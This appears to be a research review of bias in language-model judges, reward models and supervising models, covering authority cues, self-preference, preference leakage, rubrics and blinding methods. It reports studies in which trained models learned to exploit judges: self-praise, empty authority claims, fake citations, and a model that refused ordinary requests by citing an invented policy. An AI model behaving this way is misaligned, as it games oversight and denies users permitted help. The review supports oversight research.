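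The likely weakness is that nobody ran the tests. The model worked out the expected answers and traced the program's behaviour without running it, so a comment could still influence how it read the code. Running a test gives the same result whatever the comment says.

### Notes attached to competing patches

*Bias in the Loop* puts the cue in the judge's instructions rather than in the code. Zhao and colleagues used 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, each with one right answer and one wrong. The tasks were generating code, repairing code and writing unit tests (small tests of individual functions). The judge read a short note about each answer and chose which answer was better.

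The study covers twelve kinds of cue, including answer order, popularity, tone, length and group identity. Its "authority" cue is a note that describes the first answer as following a standard expert handbook and the second as taking an unconventional approach. It isn't about the author's rank. Two other cues do concern the source. One credits the first answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known coding system, and the second to an anonymous one. The other credits the first answer to the judge's own model family.

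The note always favoured the first answer, which was correct in half the cases. The table below shows by how many percentage points the notes moved choices towards that answer, averaged over both halves.

| First answer described as | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: generation / repair / tests | Qwen3-4B: generation / repair / tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in tone | 34 / 31 / 26 | 9 / 8 / 9 |
| A refined revision | 27 / 25 / 25 | 10 / 11 / 0 |
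| Following an expert handbook | 19 / 19 / 19 | 4 / 6 / −2 |
| Written by AlphaCode2 | 5 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 2 / −8 |
| Written by the judge's model family | 0 / 2 / −4 | 1 / 0 / −3 |

The handbook note raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on code generation from 61% to 78% when the favoured answer was right, and lowered it from 44% to 24% when the favoured answer was wrong.

Notes about the work's quality influenced verdicts far more than notes about who wrote it. This fits the results for "correct code" and the expert comment, and the finding that a model's risk rating for an insecure patch hardly changed when the prompt said the model had written it.

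These judges are weak, though. Without notes, Qwen2.5-Coder was right on only 53% of code-generation pairs and 50% of test pairs, so it was almost guessing and had little judgment of its own to weigh against a note. Because the general-purpose Qwen gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, its results may compare different sets of problems. Zhao and colleagues also never attached the favourable note to the second answer, so these figures include any effect the notes had on the judges' preference for one position.

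The study also reports results for a GPT model, but all 33 overall changes in accuracy listed for it match those for Qwen3-4B to two decimal places, although the two models started from different accuracies. Two independent experiments would not produce this match, so the GPT figures can't count as separate evidence until they are explained or corrected.

### Rank and AI use before human reviewers

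In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) controlled the author's details much more closely. They had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, each from an invented author with the title "Level 1 Engineer" or "Principal Engineer". The commit message stated whether AI had helped generate the code. The researchers randomly combined code, titles and AI statements for each engineer.

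Engineers rated code under the senior title 0.15 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of quality, readability and security, and they rated the senior authors' competence 0.18 standard deviations higher. Both differences are small, and the title did not affect the number of comments or the engineers' willingness to recommend the author for a job.

Disclosing AI use changed the competence rating by −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. This rules out a large penalty but not a very small one. At least some engineers noticed the disclosure, because 28 of 238 written responses mentioned AI when the message disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when it didn't.

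The questionnaire may have exaggerated the contrast between the two cues. It included a question about the author's seniority just before the ratings but none about AI use. The study also lacked a version without a job title, so what Butler and colleagues call a junior penalty could equally be a senior bonus.

To estimate how much this bias matters in practice, they compared it with data from more than two million code reviews at Google. Senior engineers there had only 0.38 times the odds of heavy pushback that junior engineers had. A standard formula converts this ratio into standard deviations:

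d = ln(0.38) × √3/π ≈ −0.53

The experiment's 0.18 is about a third of 0.53, so bias might account for about a third of the gap at Google. Butler and colleagues treat this as only a rough guide, because competence ratings and pushback are different outcomes.

### Why only some studies find an AI penalty

Earlier studies did find a penalty for AI use or authorship. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which participants trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even for proofreading. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. Huang and colleagues found that software engineers rejected patches more often when the label named a machine as the author.

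Familiarity with AI could explain much of the disagreement. The penalty in Gai and colleagues' study was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code. However, people who adopt AI early may also differ in other ways that affect their reviews.

The labels also described different kinds of authorship. Huang and colleagues' label presented the machine as the sole author, while the Microsoft disclosure named a human author who had used AI as a tool. The AI reviewers of conference papers treated AI assistance and full AI authorship differently. But an AI-author label had no detectable effect in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, reported by Rahman and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision.

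Reviewers may also rate AI-labelled code the same as human-labelled code but demand more before they approve it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 44% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept changes without further explanation if the changes had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the paper reports these differences as upper bounds. Participants in the Microsoft experiment were never asked for an approval decision, so the experiment could have missed such a difference.

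Eye-tracking evidence suggests that an authorship label can change how people review code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. On one complex 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The labels did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness.

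Participants may have spent the extra time for reasons other than distrust. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt, for instance by checking the code against it. Twelve participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI concentrated on style and consistency, and those who distrusted it on logic. The study didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

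### The missing audit of model reviewers

*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of gender, is the closest thing to an audit of how model reviewers treat different authors. People solved short programming tasks with a chatbot, and several models then reviewed the results. The models approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16 for the Llama models.

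This doesn't show that the models reacted to gender, because the women and men had submitted different programs. The two groups' code passed tests at similar rates, but it could still differ in ways a reviewer would notice. The 1,067 reviews also cover only 97 submissions, and repeated reviews of the same program aren't independent, so the reported p-value (about 0.008) is probably too low.

Results for people also do not automatically apply to models. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automated judges with developers who had chosen between two pieces of AI-written code. The best judges matched the developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, even after the researchers excluded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In chat-based programming, the judges preferred longer explanations,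 while the developers preferred shorter ones. A model might therefore ignore a job title that impresses engineers, or mark code down for a disclosure of AI use that they accept.

Researchers could easily audit models directly by giving them the four pieces of code from the Microsoft experiment under a junior title, a senior title and no title, and comparing approvals as well as ratings. In a separate test, they could add and remove the co-author line that Claude Code inserts by default. Neither the Microsoft experiment nor the two studies of code judges tested the effect of that line.

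## What happens when a biased judge trains or supervises another model?

A trained model can inherit a judge's bias about authors without seeing an author label. If the label usually accompanies a certain style, training can reward that style instead. Some training methods cancel part of the bias, while others increase it.

### From a label to a reward

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, write in this form:

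P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judge's choices as closely as possible.

Suppose answer A is slightly worse than answer B and scores 0.4 lower, so the judge chooses A 40% of the time. If labeling A as written by an expert raises its score by 0.6 and leaves B's unchanged, A leads by 0.2 and the judge chooses it 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the worse answer higher.

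The reward model usually receives only the question and the answer, not the note in the judge's instructions. If a developer put the expert note on A or B at random, the judge would choose A 55% of the time when the note was on A and 27% when it was on B. The average is 41%, so the reward model would learn almost the right scores.

True labels are more dangerous than random ones because they correlate with other features of the text. If experts tend to use more technical terms, the reward model can learn to reward technical terms, whoever uses them. If the claim of expertise is in the answer itself ("As a cardiologist, I would..."), the reward model can learn to reward those words directly.

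The experiments on human, AI and expert labels tested only prompted judges. They show that these labels can bias a judge's verdicts, but not how strongly a reward model would react to the same labels, or how much of the bias would carry over to a model trained on the reward model's scores.

### When the bias cancels

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a bonus or penalty b that applies to both answers drops out:

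(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B

A judge that marks down all AI-written work by the same amount does no harm when every candidate carries the AI label. This situation is common because developers often sample several answers to a prompt from one model.

The same cancellation occurs in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of training by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge scores them all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the formula that turns these scores into training signals:

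relative reward = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Adding b to every score raises the mean by b and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the normalized scores stay the same. They can change, however, if the bonus would push some scores past the end of the rating scale. On a scale that ends at 9, a one-point bonus turns scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 into 7, 8, 9 and 9, so the model's best answer no longer gets a higher score than its second best.

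The formula can magnify a cue's effect if only some answers in the group contain it. Suppose eight answers are equally good and one cites an expert. Its relative reward is about 2.5 whether the judge's bonus for the citation is 0.6 points or 0.06, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to the bonus. Ordinary differences between the other answers would dilute the effect, but a small bias can still determine which answer gets the highest reward when the judge would otherwise score them almost equally.

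A bias that lowers every score equally does not cancel out when answers must reach a fixed pass mark. If a developer keeps only answers that score at least 7, and an AI label lowers every score by 0.3, the filter drops answers that would have scored between 7 and 7.3, even though the ranking is unchanged. If the collection also contains human-written answers that lose no points, the filter shifts the training data towards human writing.

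Developers also filter by agreement, keeping only examples on which several judges give the same verdict. This removes random errors but keeps shared ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges (five open models with two prompts each) and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By their calculation, the ten votes carried only as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. They didn't vary author labels, but a label that sways most judges in the same direction would also produce shared errors.

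### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a gender bias, rather than an authorship bias, from preference labels to fine-tuned models. Their models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people whose names and pronouns varied. The researchers corrupted the preference labels by changing some choices that went against the gender stereotype to ones that followed it. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers, and fine-tuned the recommending models on the answers picked.

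The more labels were corrupted, the more often the trained models made stereotypical recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The later steps of the chain can therefore pass on a bias largely intact.

Bias from an author label might not pass to a reward model as easily as a job stereotype. The recommended job appears in the answer, so the reward model could learn the stereotype directly, whereas a label in the judge's instructions affects the reward model only if it correlates with some feature of the text.

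Style is the most likely such feature, and reward models respond to it. Shinoda and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX on pairs of answers where the better one was known. It chose correctly 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave answers about 20% longer after training on FsfairX's preferences.

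Some of the extra length was useful, since the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 26% to 38%. But when the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the corrected win rate reached 44%, and the answers were shorter than before training. They tested only features of style, not author labels.

### Learning to sound authoritative

Training can teach a model to exploit its judge's bias even if the model has no information about that bias. Among thousands of answers, a few will happen to mention a credential, cite a source or include self-praise. If the judge gives those answers higher scores, training makes the model produce such phrases more often.

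Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a known bias to a judge:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer contains the cue, otherwise 0)

When self-praise was the cue that earned a bonus, a small Qwen model learned to praise its own answers in both instruction-following tasks and medical conversations. The medical training lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

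The bonus was large, so the result shows what a strong bias can do, but not how biased a typical judge is. The model also failed to exploit the bonus in two of the eight combinations of cue and task. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced those cues, so it had little chance to learn that they earned the bonus.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. They estimate how many undeserved rewards a trick will earn in each training step:

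exposure = N × p × f

A trick's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it earns per training step. It equals the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share that use the trick and the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 61% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards. In the 12 main runs where a small model learned to cheat at maths, it always learned the trick with the highest exposure first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six of those runs.

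One of the tricks was an empty claim of authority. In a separate test, the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time and unsupported explanations 90% of the time. The model being trained still learned the authority claim first in both runs because it wrote that claim several times as often, though in one run the explanation later became more common. Whether a judge's bias harms training can therefore depend on how often the model being trained writes the kind of text the bias favors.

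Lyu and colleagues had to add the tricks to the model's earlier training, because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained any of them. Cheating emerged only on hard problems, where an answer that used a trick successfully was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. A newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted almost none of the tricks, so bare claims may matter less as judges improve.

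More elaborate claims can still fool strong judges, and a model can learn to make them without planted examples. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with rewards from a judge that reasoned before scoring. Late in training, the model began to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add an assessment that approved the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard, gave these answers high scores. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. New instructions aimed at this behaviour didn't stop GPT-OSS-120B from rewarding it.

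The invented policy works as an appeal to authority, but the answers also contained text that imitated the boundary between the answer and the judge's instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the appeal.

Citations are a more ordinary way to signal authority. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward that favoured citations raised citation patterns in a legal model's output from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. Some of the case names looked like garbled versions of famous ones, but the extraction software also cut names short, so each would need checking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a preference model whose inputs covered only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It favoured text from models that had been through post-training, the stage that includes learning from preferences. This shows that a reward that ignores whether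 sources exist could encourage false citations, but it doesn't prove that preference training causes them.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller model, called the student, on answers written by a strong model. If the same strong model or a related one then grades the student, it may favor answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) name this problem in *Preference Leakage* and measure it by having two judges compare two students, one trained on each judge's answers.

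The leakage score is based on how far a student's win rate from its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

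| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. It also depended on how the students were trained. When GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels, not answers to copy, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so labels seem to pass on less of a judge's preferences than its written answers do.

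The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, so recognition probably doesn't explain why they favoured those answers. A small classifier trained to identify the source was right 82% of the time, which means the students had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test, removing the style of the answers cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. All these models are now old, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

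### Reviewers that see one another

Scalable oversight often uses several reviewers, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. If two reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time.

Suppose the second reviewer now sees the first one's verdict and adopts it in 30% of the cases where they disagree. Misleading notes from supposed experts have overturned correct verdicts at about that rate. When the first reviewer is wrong, the second is now wrong 44% of the time, so both are wrong in 8.8% of cases, more than twice as many as before. The second reviewer is still right 80% of the time, because it also gives up some wrong verdicts when the first is right. Testing its accuracy would therefore not show that the pair has become a much weaker safeguard.

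Real judges differ in how they respond to peers' opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, a model answered a question, read the opinions of six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the same final answer with and without those opinions in view. Of the six judges, Mistral 7B most clearly favoured answers shown with correct opinions. On one benchmark, six correct opinions multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9, and six wrong ones divided them by the same factor. Four others, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, moved in the opposite direction, and Qwen2.5 7B showed no clear direction.

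These directions don't show which judges trusted the opinions. A judge that believed the incorrect opinions would lower its rating of an answer that contradicted them but might raise its rating of one that adopted them, and the analysis doesn't separate the two cases.

The opinions also changed the answers. Six wrong opinions raised the answers' average support for the wrong claim from 14% to 33%, while six right ones lowered it only to 9%. Judges rated the revised answers 0.07 to 0.15 points lower out of 5 when the claims had been attributed to named people than when the same claims had been repeated without names. The judges saw no names, so the drop reflects worse answers rather than a reaction to the names. The study used prompted judges and simulated opinions, and didn't train a model on the ratings.

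Similar problems arise in debate, where two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. A name attached to one debater can act like the bonus in the Bradley–Terry example, and the judge also has to read each side's claims about the other. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* cites work by Ma and colleagues in which debate among several judges amplified some biases, including the tendency to follow the majority.

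### Supervisors that resemble the model they supervise

Similarity between two models can bias supervision even when nobody names an author. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure it by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

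If two models are each right 90% of the time, they would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The pattern extended beyond family bias, with all nine judges giving higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

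Similarity also limits what one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, a method that can produce a student better than its teacher. The students improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and gained more on tasks where teacher and student made different mistakes. This relationship weakened but remained after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. The results are correlational because nobody knows how to make two models less alike without changing their abilities.

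Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. More recently, Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five weaker open models. At an error rate of 8%, this correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Adding a judge from a different company therefore catches far fewer errors than the judges' accuracy suggests.

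Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a commercial model built for such decisions, and found that the LLMs also made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently.

### Rubrics as a partial defence

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

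R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A label can change this reward only by changing the verdict on a criterion. If an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and an expert's name changes one borderline verdict from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0.7 to 0.8. If the judge checks properly, the name can't affect the verdict on a criterion that leaves no room for interpretation, such as whether the answer gives the correct dose.

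In the gender experiment, rubrics stopped most of the bias from reaching the trained models. Gaebler and colleagues wrote 329 criteria based on Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and estimated the weights of 89 of them from preference labels. One criterion recorded whether a model treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. The reward could therefore penalise unequal treatment but could not directly favour the stereotype, no matter how many labels favoured it. A rubric with no criterion for who seems to have written an answer might block author bias in the same way, unless other criteria happen to track the author's style.

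Visible weights can also reveal an unwanted incentive. The preferences of one model, Gemma, produced a positive weight for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could fix this by turning the reward into a penalty. But they tested these rewards only by using them to choose among ready-made answers, which gives a model no chance to search for weaknesses in the rubric.

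Models trained directly against a rubric find weaknesses in the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria that a model had just begun to meet, according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medical training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judges often gave credit for partly met criteria or for points that the answer only implied.

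A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. Even when the stronger judge was used for training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers became less accurate and less concise. Liu and colleagues also gave rubrics to judges that didn't reason before scoring. These judges then agreed more with the stronger judge, but models trained against them still learned to exploit them.

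Rubrics do not make a judge impartial towards its own work either. Pombal and colleagues tested prompted judges on unlabelled answers. The judges showed much less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they chose between two answers, but about as much as when they scored answers directly. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria that subtract points, and stronger for topics such as communication than for accuracy.

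Researchers have proposed two ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Both target how the model being trained uses the rubric, so bias can still enter the reward if the judge applies the same criterion more leniently under one author's name than another's.

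## How can the cues be hidden from the judge?

The simplest way to hide the cues is to delete the names. The most thorough is to rewrite the work so that its style no longer identifies the author. Between these extremes, a developer can move the work into a new conversation or send it to a copy of the judge that never receives the author's details. Telling the judge to ignore a cue takes the least effort, but the judge still sees the cue, and the method works poorly.

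### Deleting what the prompt states

Before the judge's prompt is built, a program should remove names, job titles, email addresses, model names, co-author lines, footers and earlier verdicts from the stored record. It should also give each item an arbitrary code so that another program can later match verdicts to authors. Copying only approved fields into the prompt is safer than deleting forbidden ones, because any field that nobody thought about is left out by default.

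A placeholder such as "Author: unknown" can itself act as a cue. In the experiments on source labels, judges often ranked work labeled "unknown" last. Leaving the author line out of every prompt avoids this.

Removing the labels that show who wrote each answer can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debates in which copies of one model answer a question, read another copy's answer and then answer again. When two copies of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed on a medical question, each switched to the other's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the prompt no longer identified which answer was whose, they switched 51% of the time and kept their own answer 49% of the time. This made the model 64% less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, but also 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

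Some imbalance remained for other models. Without the labels, Mistral 7B still kept its own answer more often than it switched (46% against 30%) on school maths problems. Both answers came from the same model, so a difference in style probably doesn't explain the imbalance, but the order of the answers could. These models were debating rather than grading, but a judge that reads an earlier verdict faces much the same choice.

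Developers can't delete cues they can't see, such as the tags in the replayed GPT-5.2 conversations. Each tag was an encoded message identifier that the evaluation software added when it sent the saved conversation to another provider as plain text.

Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier assistant turns, with and without the tags. In ordinary chats, the "attribution rate" was 10% (10 of 100) without the tags and 34% (34 of 99) with them. They don't define this rate, but it is apparently the share of "not me" answers, since Opus sometimes cited the tags as evidence that another author had written the text. In coding sessions, the rate fell from 51% to 43% with the tags, a difference of only four sessions out of 47. The experiment measured guesses about authorship rather than scores, so it doesn't show that the tags would have changed a verdict.

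The researchers recommend searching the raw request sent to the model's provider for names, model identifiers and unexpected tags. A developer can also compare the requests for two items by different authors, since these should differ only in the work and the item code. Tool calls need the same checks because their format varies between systems.

### Moving the work into a new conversation

Deleting names doesn't prevent self-attribution bias if the work is still in the judge's own turn. The remedy is to copy the work into a user message in a new conversation, which Khullar and colleagues describe as a relatively easy way to avoid the failures in their experiments.

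*Cross-Context Review* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. A model produces a document or program in one session, and the user exports only the finished work. The user then gives it to a new session, with a standard prompt to review it for factual accuracy, consistency, fitness for its setting, possible misreadings and missing parts. The findings go to whoever is revising the work.

The benefit in that study was small. Song (2026) reanalysed its data in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Song compared F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are real. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because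 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

This is compatible with the much larger effects in the self-attribution experiments. Judges in those experiments gave a rating, which a lenient judge can easily raise. Song's reviewers had to list errors, which may push even a lenient reviewer to look for some. Also, only the original session contained the user's request, and knowing what the user wanted may have helped the same-session reviewer enough to offset some leniency.

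The judge sometimes has to stay in the same conversation, for example because it needs the results of many earlier tool calls. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested a lighter remedy for this case. They planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning, asked the model to check its work, and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. In other runs, they repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory.

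In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these roles significantly raised the rejection rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected wrong arithmetic in 53% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning and in 93% when a user message repeated it. Each figure is based on only 30 cases. The repetition also meant that the model saw the claim twice, the second time on its own, so the role wasn't the only change. In a further test on one model, separating the claim from the surrounding text accounted for part of the increase and the role label for the rest.

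The technique made models report errors more often but didn't make their final answers more accurate, because they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. That is still an improvement for a judge whose task is to report faults. The wording around the claim also matters. Models adopted a wrong claim from an outside role in at most 3.3% of cases by default, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed this resistance.

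Putting the work in a user message adds another cue, because the judge may assume that the user wrote it and try to please them. A neutral introduction such as "Review the following patch" is therefore better than "Review my patch". Moving the work to a new conversation also leaves its text unchanged, so a judge can still favour its own style.

### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

The best evidence on instructions concerns race, gender and sycophancy, not authorship. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They presented each decision with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither. The version with neither showed what the model decided when it was actually blind to both, so the researchers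 could measure how far its other answers were from that baseline.

The distance is in log-odds. If a blind model has a 50% chance of answering yes, a shift of 1.34 towards yes raises that chance to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98%. The table gives the average distance in either direction and how often each model used a tool that the next part describes.

| Instruction | Distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, GPT-4.1 | Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use, GPT-4.1 |
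|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 | 30% | 24% |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 | 8% | 35% |
| Consider only a redacted version shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black applicants under each of the first three instructions. Much of the added distance may come from a general shift in the answers. Qwen, for example, became more likely to say yes to everyone. The experiment had no placebo instruction, so it can't show how much adding any sentence would have moved the answers.

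The last row covers redaction within the judge's conversation. The models saw the full case, then a correctly redacted version, and were then asked to consider only the redacted version. Differences between groups were no longer significant, but the decisions were still far from blind.

Instructions can also overcorrect. In a second experiment, the models chose sides in 60 disputes, with the labels "my side" and "their side" swapped between the same two accounts. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.3 on the log-odds scale. When the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.9. An instruction to disregard an expert's name could likewise lead a judge to mark the expert down, and only an audit would reveal the bias.

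### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Unlike a human examiner, a language model can consult a copy of itself that never saw the cue. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new conversation with the same model and returns the answer. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, they can't affect the copy's decision.

The models used the tool in at most 35% of cases under any instruction, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. Their redactions were also incomplete. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either in its calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its calls and explicitly stated the person's gender in 16%. Some calls omitted the question the copy was supposed to answer.

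The researchers therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and gave each model the answer that a copy of it had given to the redacted text. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than under any instruction alone, and no significant bias for or against a group remained.

In the disputes, the copy saw "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "my side" and "their side". Sycophancy fell sharply but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they saw an unbiased answer and overrode it. The pattern also fits a model that weighs the copy's opinion against its own biased one without being aware of the bias.

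The safest design for a judge is to have ordinary software redact the cues, send the result to a new conversation, and record the verdict from that conversation as final. The model then can't skip the redaction tool, leak a name or overrule the verdict. This combines deletion with a new conversation, so it has the weaknesses of both. The study used only two models, one of them small and neither recent, so newer models may be better at following instructions to ignore a cue.

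### Rewriting the style

Hiding stylistic cues requires authorship obfuscation, which means rewriting a text so that its style no longer reveals its author. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) began by having a model other than the judge replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding any word that appeared in the question. The judges compared pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each answer came with a short reason. The key cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right.

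This was enough to reduce both recognition and self-preference in the five main judges. The researchers give exact figures for four others:

| Judge | Identifies its own answer, before and after | Chooses its own wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 73.2%, 66.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 71.2%, 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 71.7%, 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 39.4%, 36.1% |

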